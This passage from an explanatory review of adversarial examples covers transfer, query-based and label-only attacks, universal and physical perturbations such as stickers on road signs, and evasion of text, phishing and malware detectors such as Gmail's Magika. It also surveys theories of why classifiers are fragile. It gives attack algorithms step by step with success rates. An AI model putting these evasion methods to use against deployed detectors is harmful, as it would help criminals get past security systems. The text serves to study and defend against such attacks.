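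Xie and colleagues added input diversity. Before computing each gradient, their attack randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros, with a probability of one half, so the perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions. A third remedy is to attack several substitutes by averaging their logits. The table shows the share of images on which each version fooled a network the attacker had not used, with a budget of 15 brightness levels. The last column is for an Inception-ResNet-v2 network trained partly on adversarial examples made on other networks.

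| Attack | One substitute, tested on Inception-v4 | Six substitutes, tested on Inception-v4 | Six substitutes, tested on the defended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 14.8% | 36.4% | 8.8% |
| With input diversity | 35.5% | 67.9% | 30.4% |
| With momentum | 36.6% | 65.9% | 15.8% |
| With both | 63.9% | 80.6% | 39.4% |

The attack with momentum won a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. Xie and colleagues report that adding input diversity raised its average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0% against six defences and baselines from that competition. But three of those six targets were also among the eight substitute models used to craft the attack. On the other three, the combined attack succeeded on 20%, 70% and 64% of images.

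Making another network give a particular wrong label is much harder. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made targeted examples on single ImageNet networks, and other networks gave the chosen label at most 4% of the time. When they used four substitute networks, a fifth gave the chosen label between 11% and 46% of the time, but the distortion also rose, from about 23 to about 30 brightness levels (root mean square). They then sent the images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service that they had not queried to build a substitute. Of the targeted images made on four networks, 76% received labels irrelevant to the true content and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made on one network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged closeness by eye because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

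Transfer has improved considerably since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 attacks under common settings, with a budget of 16/255. In most of the tests, they made untargeted examples on ResNet-50 and tried them on 12 other networks, five of them defended. The basic iterative method fooled these 12 networks on an average of 22% of images, momentum on 33%, and momentum with input diversity on 46%. The best attack, OPS, which combines many image transformations with random perturbations, averaged 90%. It fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design from ResNet-50, on 90.6% of images, compared with 7.5% for the basic method.

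The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, even on images that the network would have misclassified anyway, which probably explains why nearly every weak attack scored about 40% on the adversarially trained network. The 60.9% that OPS scored on that network therefore overstates its advantage there. Targeted transfer also remains uneven. L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to apply, produced the chosen label on 41% to 94% of images for the undefended networks, but on less than 3% for four of the five defences.

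In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones. Publishing a robust model can therefore give attackers a better substitute model.

### Querying the target directly

An attacker who can see class scores does not need a substitute, because small changes to the input reveal the gradient. Take the three-input classifier from the last section, with a score of 0.15 at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Raising the first input by 0.01 gives 0.17 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.13. The difference, 0.04, divided by the distance of 0.02, gives 2, which is the weight on that input. For a network, the same calculation estimates one component of the gradient:

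$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th value and $h$ is a small number. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value, so one full gradient for an ImageNet image of 150,528 values would take 301,056 queries, and an attack needs many gradients.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, reduced the cost by estimating a random batch of 128 components at a time and by searching for a small perturbation that they then enlarged to the size of the image. Their untargeted attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of ImageNet test images, but it still used several hundred thousand queries per image. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead moved all the pixels at once in random directions $u_i$, and weighted each direction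 by how much it changed the loss:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\right] u_i$$

The gradient estimate is noisy but usually accurate enough for PGD to work. With an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels), the targeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of ImageNet images with a median of 11,550 queries.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) dropped gradients altogether in *Square Attack*. The L∞ version works by random search:

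1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, with each colour value moved up or down by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and for each colour channel set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Query the model. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

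With the same budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack fooled ResNet-50 on every test image, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On Inception-v3 it failed on 0.3% of images and averaged 197 queries. The 11,550 figure above is not directly comparable because it comes from a targeted attack, which on ImageNet has to reach one particular class out of 999 wrong ones. The untargeted results show that keeping an undefended network's weights secret gives little protection if attackers can see its scores.

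### When the model returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the model's predicted label learns almost nothing from small changes to the original image, because nearly all of them leave the label unchanged. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, or a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then alternates between a small random step that keeps the distance to the original roughly constant and a small step towards the original, rejecting any move that makes the label correct again. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary until it looks like the original. The attack adjusts its step sizes so that about half the random steps produce an image that is still misclassified.

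The Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, so it is best judged by how close it can bring that image to the original while keeping it misclassified. On ImageNet networks, its final perturbations were comparable in size to those of gradient-based attacks. It also worked on two of Clarifai's commercial models. However, attacking a single image could take hundreds of thousands of queries.

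Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made better use of each label. Each round has three steps:

1. Use binary search to find the boundary on the line between the current misclassified image and the original.
2. Query many slightly perturbed copies of the boundary image. Add up the random directions that gave a wrong label, subtract those that gave the right one, and average. The result estimates the direction that leads most directly away from the correct region.
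3. Step in that direction, check that the label is still wrong, and return to step 1.

The attack uses 100 copies in the first round and increases that number in proportion to the square root of the round number, so 50 rounds take about 24,000 queries. Given the same number of queries, up to 25,000, it found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack in tests on MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet networks. Labels still give an attacker much less information than scores. When Ilyas and colleagues adapted their targeted attack to use only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to about 2.7 million.

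A service can also watch for thousands of near-identical queries, or charge for them. An attacker who relies on transfer can prepare everything offline and may need only one attempt.

### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single one can work for most images. Their algorithm builds a perturbation $v$ from a sample of training images:

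1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Take the next image, $x_i$. If $x_i + v$ already gets a different label from $x_i$, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra perturbation, $\Delta v_i$, that changes the label of $x_i + v$.
4. Replace $v$ with $v + \Delta v_i$, projected back into the budget.
5. Go through the whole sample again until $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

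They ran it on 10,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 10 brightness levels, then tested the resulting perturbation on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. It changed over 93% of the labels given by two older networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, and 78% to 84% of those given by four others, including ResNet-152. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These rates count any change of label, even on images that the network had already misclassified, so the drop in accuracy would be somewhat smaller.

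The perturbations also transfer between networks. One computed for VGG-19 changed 54% to 74% of labels on the other five networks, and the rate was at least 39% for every pairing of networks. Most of the new labels came from a few "dominant" classes, although the algorithm did not target any class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space.

Such a perturbation needs no computation at the moment of attack, which suits an attacker who has little time or cannot see the image in advance. But it must still line up with the image pixel by pixel, which an attacker can rarely arrange in front of a camera.

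### From pixels to objects

When an attacker prints a perturbation and a camera photographs it, distance, angle, lighting and the printer's limited colours all alter it, but some perturbations still fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues used a phone to photograph printed FGSM examples with an ε of 16 brightness levels, and the classifier got about two-thirds of the photographs wrong. Perturbations from the iterative method were less likely to work after printing and photographing, which the researchers attributed to the finer patterns that method produces.

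Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made survival part of the optimisation. They chose a range of transformations that a camera might introduce, such as rotation, scaling, changes of brightness and noise, and maximised the average probability of the target class over all of them:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\log p_t(\tau(x+\delta))\right]$$

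Here $\tau$ is one transformation drawn from the range $\mathcal{T}$, and $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. The full objective also penalises visible differences from the original. At each step, the attack averages the gradients over a few randomly drawn transformations. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). For solid objects, the transformations include rendering a 3D model from different viewpoints, and the attack alters the object's surface colours. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle this way and took 100 photographs of it from various angles. Inception-v3 classified it as a rifle in 82, as another wrong class in 16 and as a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs classified as espresso and 31 as another wrong class.

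In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used a visible change confined to a small region of the image. The attacker may alter that region as much as they like but leaves the rest alone, a restriction that some defences use to prove robustness. The researchers optimised one patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in any scene, without the attacker needing to know what else would be in view. In their demonstration, a network classified a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but answered "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed patch lay next to the banana.

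Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, had earlier confined the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames, which cover about 6.5% of a face image. They also used a loss that favours smooth patterns and colours a printer can reproduce. They tested the printed frames on three wearers and two face-recognition networks. The wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of images. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. It worked in at least 87% of images for four of the six pairings of wearer and target, but in only about 16% for the other two. The researchers took the photographs in a room without outside windows to avoid extreme changes in lighting.

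### Do attacks on road signs work against cars?

Road signs are harder to attack because a moving car's camera captures them outdoors and from changing distances. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised black and white stickers for a stop sign using photographs taken under varying conditions. In stationary tests at several angles and distances of up to 40 feet, a sign classifier labelled the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in every photograph. In video from a moving car, it did so in 84.8% of the frames tested.

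That classifier received images already cropped to the sign, but a car's software must first find the sign in the scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested signs from the same project on two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and found that the signs fooled neither. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues responded with an attack designed for detectors. It hid a stop sign from YOLO in over 85% of video frames indoors but only 63.5% outdoors.

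*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In a broader study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading brands in the US against published attacks that hide signs. Because the cars' software is secret, they built the attacks on public substitute models and hoped they would also work on the cars. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor reproduction of the attacks is unlikely to explain the difference, because they performed about as well as published, or better, on the original substitute models. However, the attack had a 100% success rate against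 at least one type of sign recognition.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore keep it hidden for as long as the car could detect it. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, and frames are independent, it hides the sign in all of 20 frames only 12% of the time. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one detection is enough. Under the same assumption, an attack with only a 10% chance of working in each frame works at least once in 20 frames 88% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative. But when Wang and colleagues took memorisation into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded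 6.6% of the time or less, even with full access to the model.

So a frame-by-frame success rate is weak evidence of what a car will do. The results also do not show that cars are safe from such attacks, because the attackers in this test had no access to the cars' models and did not design their attacks around the memory.

### Text and malware

In text and software, an attacker cannot change every value slightly, and a change can destroy the meaning of a sentence or stop a program from running. Attacks on text classifiers therefore usually search through substitutions, such as synonyms for the words that affect the score most. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, did this to a film review classifier based on the language model BERT, and cut its accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words. But Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating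 Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that two such attacks often changed the meaning of the text, and that 38% of their examples contained new grammatical errors. When they tightened the rules to prevent this, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. For malware, *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an attacker may use gradients to plan changes to a detector's input features, but must then build a working file with those features. Attackers commonly do this by adding content that the program never runs, much as Biggio and colleagues added keywords in their PDF attack.

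### Do real attackers use these methods?

Criminals have strong reasons to evade spam filters, malware scanners and phishing detectors, so these are sensible places to look for adversarial examples in use. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's working deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which needed human help. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

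Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query attacks may be even harder against real systems. The researchers describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale activity such as repeated queries. The final decision is neither immediate nor visible to the sender, so an attacker lacks the feedback that Square Attack or HopSkipJump needs.

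This evidence could miss successful attacks. The phishing sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain, and a successful adversarial example might make it confident that the page was harmless. Victims may also never learn why a detector failed, and then nobody would report the incident. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. When asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer that they "cannot prove it (yet)".

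Lists of "real-world" attacks also need careful reading, because they can include attacks by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It points out that academics carried out some of the attacks, on production systems but without malice, and that it is often unclear who would gain from doing the same.

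*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify malware files in 90% of cases, so the files could reach the wrong scanner and get through. Google has since deployed a defence, and changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time against it. The researchers used gradients to choose which bytes to change, but they note that a criminal could instead try random changes and keep the most effective ones.

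For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese, rather than a search of its own, for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever having used gradients. It also argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical there because outsiders cannot normally see or query the detector, and that blind changes to network traffic are easier and need no knowledge of the model.

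## Why are accurate classifiers so easily fooled?

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the adversarial examples they had found might lie in image space like rational numbers among the real numbers. A real number picked at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as you like. This would explain why ordinary test images rarely hit such errors while an attacker always finds one nearby. It does not explain why a network would learn such a strange function, or why networks trained on different data make some of the same mistakes. Researchers have since proposed several better explanations, some of which are compatible with each other.

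### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too simple, not too complex. Take a linear score with $n$ inputs, whose weights have an average absolute size of $m$. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

$$\sum_i \varepsilon |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The budget ε limits each change separately, so the total effect can grow with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has $n$ = 3,072 values. With weights of size $m$ = 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, changes that match the signs of the weights move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, or about 0.96. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. The aligned changes have $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect, or about 55 times. Random noise would have to exceed the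 whole brightness range to match them.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that this near-linearity is enough to make networks vulnerable. When they moved an MNIST image along the FGSM direction, the network's logits changed in long, nearly straight segments, and the label stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Errors therefore fill broad regions instead of tiny pockets, so a perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction. This helps to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

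Different models also tend to agree on the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues examined adversarial examples made for a maxout network that also fooled a second model. A linear model gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points, did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that networks trained on the same task partly resemble the same linear classifier.

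### Is linearity really the cause?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of an unaltered image also grows with $n$. If the score and the attack's effect grow at the same rate, extra inputs give the attacker no advantage. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of test images took a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) at both sizes. This shows that $\varepsilon m n$ on its own predicts little, but it doesn't rule out an effect of dimension in richer data, because enlarged images contain little new detail.

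They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore turns the right half from black to grey and then to white, at which point a person would change the label too. Being linear and having many inputs (10,000 here) is therefore not enough to give a classifier adversarial examples.

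*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested whether networks are linear close to an image. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide image space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. The paper's method finds every point where a straight line through image space passes from one region to the next. The line from an image to its FGSM example would stay within one region if the network were linear around the image, but it crossed many. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction did. The gradients also differed considerably between regions, and using the gradient at the original image to approximate the gradients along the line gave an average error of more than 250%.

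This rules out the literal version of the linear explanation. A weaker version may still hold, because only the gradient's component along the attacker's line affects the attack, and that component can stay fairly steady while the gradient changes in thousands of other directions. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner observed nearly linear logits on the way to an adversarial example. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary ones, which means they were more linear. If too much linearity were the problem, robust networks should have been less linear.

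### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that real images occupy only a thin part of image space. A decision boundary can separate the classes within that part and still lie very close to all of it.

A classifier can label every test image correctly even when its decision boundary is very close to all of them. Suppose images have two inputs, with every image of class A at (1, 0) and every image of class B at (−1, 0). One classifier uses the sign of $x_1$, and another uses the sign of $x_1 + 100x_2$. Both classify all the data correctly, because $x_2$ is always zero. The first boundary is at a distance of 1 from every image, but the second is only about 0.01 away, because $x_2$ has 100 times the weight of $x_1$. The second boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data, but ordinary test images don't reveal this because they don't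 vary in $x_2$. In a high-dimensional space, random noise is also unlikely to push an image across such a boundary, because very little of the noise is in the direction that changes the label.

The data need not be perfectly flat. Tanay and Griffin considered data whose variance is a million times smaller along the tilted direction than across the boundary. They calculated that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of such data.

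Training could produce such a tilt by overfitting, which means adapting to accidents of the training set. In their black-and-white task, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with noise. With a suitable penalty on complexity, the classifier's boundary tilted by only 3% of a right angle. Without the penalty, the classifier matched the labels of all the noise images, and its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle. This classifier's adversarial perturbations were faint and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

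They suggested that deep networks also overfit in this way, but had tested only linear classifiers. Overfitting is a poor explanation for transfer, because networks trained on different data should pick up different accidental patterns. A boundary can also tilt because a faint direction contains real information about the class, and a classifier that uses this information becomes more accurate as well as more fragile.

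### Features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain many patterns that help predict the class but can be reversed by small changes to the pixels. Suppose that, in a fixed checkerboard of pixels, every cat photograph in a dataset were two levels brighter and every dog photograph two levels darker. A classifier could separate the classes perfectly using this pattern, and an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to eight levels could reverse it.

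For two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

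A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

In their first experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a robust network by adversarial training.
2. For each training image, pick an unrelated image as a starting point. Change its pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last layer before the logits responds to it as it does to the training image.
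3. Give the result the training image's label.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test set.

If the method works, the new images contain only the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they built a second set in the same way with an ordinary network in step 1. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and reported these accuracies:

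| Training images and method | Unaltered test images | Attack with ε = 3/255 | Attack with ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

At 3/255, changing only the data raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%, so vulnerability depends partly on the data. At 8/255, the benefit was almost gone. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the network trained on the robust images again seemed to exploit non-robust features. They attribute this to robust features consisting partly of non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*,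 had also concluded that many small patterns that look meaningless alone are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always the next class on the list.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network give that class.
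4. Relabel the image with the wrong class. A person would now see, for example, a cat labelled "dog".
5. Train a new network only on these images, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, ImageNet with fewer classes | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
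| Relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call cats dogs and get nearly every test image wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also hold for unaltered photographs.

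This would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that learned more from these images.

### Features or bugs?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to these experiments. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation can also add faint traces of robust features. He estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy on randomly relabelled images. The fixed-rule version mostly avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong class.

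The definition of a useful non-robust feature is also looser than it appears. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the sum of a robust feature and a useless, fragile one formally qualifies, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could fool a classifier that relied on this sum by changing only the useless part. But a new network could learn nothing from that change, so the second experiment is evidence that networks use fragile features that are useful in themselves.

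Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not reflect any property of the data. They fool one network but do not change the answers of other networks trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such examples, the new networks reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, no better than guessing. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, about 86% of the examples returned to their original label, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

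Crawford and colleagues tested how common such bugs are in ordinary attacks by measuring how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four sister networks. They compared this change with the usual difference in output between two unaltered images from the classes involved. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful perturbations changed the output by less than a tenth of that difference, which suggests that they exploited a quirk of one network. At 8/255, the budget most papers use, the share was 0.2%. Nearly all PGD examples at that budget on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network therefore seem to involve features that its sisters also learned. These features could still be quirks of the architecture, which all five networks shared.

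Bugs and features also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from about 40% to 16%. But an attacker could still manipulate the network's features by changing pixels by only about 3 brightness levels. Adversarial training raised the change needed to about 13 levels.

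Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for other causes, and the existence of bugs doesn't undermine their main point. As long as the data contain useful non-robust features, a network trained only for accuracy will tend to use them, and an attacker can exploit this.

Their claim that people cannot make sense of these features needs more qualification. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged the perturbations that 270 networks produced for the same ImageNet photograph, using ten noisy copies for each network. Averaging cancelled out most of the noise and revealed the outline of the original object, usually with light and dark reversed. Shown only these averages, people picked the right class out of 20 about 81% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. At least some perturbations therefore work partly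 by erasing features that people also use.

### Would any classifier be vulnerable?

Other researchers have looked for mathematical reasons why vulnerability to small perturbations might be unavoidable. One approach uses concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather in unexpected places. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point is then close to zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, a cap where the first coordinate exceeds 0.042. An average point is about 0.042 from an error, and 99% of points are within about 0.084. By comparison, two random points are typically 1.41 apart. A cap is the best case for the defender, because any other region of the same size is even closer to most points.

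*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this argument for data on two concentric spheres. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi and colleagues, 2019) extended it to other distributions that are not too densely concentrated in small regions. Real images probably violate that condition, since they fill only a tiny part of image space. The conclusion would also apply to any way of labelling images, including a person's, yet perturbations within the usual budgets rarely change people's labels. Ilyas and colleagues add that these results cannot explain why researchers have been able to train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

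A second argument is that robustness takes more data. In a simplified model by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their view, because a robust classifier cannot use the information in non-robust features.

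*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One strong input equals the label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many faint inputs, say 3,072, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One faint input is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of them all has the correct sign 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can move every input by 0.1 can shift each faint input's mean from 0.05 times the label to −0.05 times the label. The average then has the wrong sign 99.7% of the time, while the strong input hardly changes.

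A classifier that uses only the strong input is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack. To exceed 95%, a classifier must follow the faint inputs whenever they disagree with the strong one, and an attacker can create that disagreement at will. In this task, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

This task assumes that images contain faint but useful evidence, and the relabelling experiment shows that real images do. It also assumes that visible evidence leaves errors that only the faint evidence can correct, which is doubtful for everyday photographs because people classify most of them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues describe another task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. So the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable, but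 it isn't always, and we can't tell from the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks which case applies to photographs.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a theorem about convolutional networks, a standard design for image classification that applies the same small filters all over an image. In a network with two classes, where the sign of the output $H(x)$ decides the label, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the sign with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input's values are not close to zero, the length of this step is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the input's own length, times a constant that depends on the network's design. Here $n$ is the number of values in the input, so $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image.

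A simplified version of the proof needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability for some constants $a$ and $C$:

1. The output is small: $|H(x)| \leq a$.
2. The gradient is not small: its length is at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$, so its length stays at or above $2C/3$.

An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$. This is more than $a$, so a positive output becomes negative. By the same argument, moving uphill makes a negative output positive.

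"Most" in the title refers to untrained networks with random weights. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Networks in use have trained weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. It does suggest that a typical network is fragile before it sees any data, and ordinary training is not designed to change this.

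### Do robust classifiers see as people do?

If ordinary networks are fragile because they use features that people ignore, a robust network might classify images more like people do. Golan and colleagues (2020) found some evidence for this in work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They made images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, and people's judgements tended to match the robust network's.

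Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported a harder test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, which kept 42% to 62% accuracy under strong attacks with a budget of 4/255. For each pair, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". This gave 1,008 images. For each image, ten of the study's 60 participants then chose between the two labels.

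Each classifier was tested on images designed to make it disagree with one of the others, and its answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the classifier. The majority vote of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they look, because the two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers. Each human answer therefore matched exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50%. If one classifier had shared people's categories, it could still have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored less than 50%. The scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

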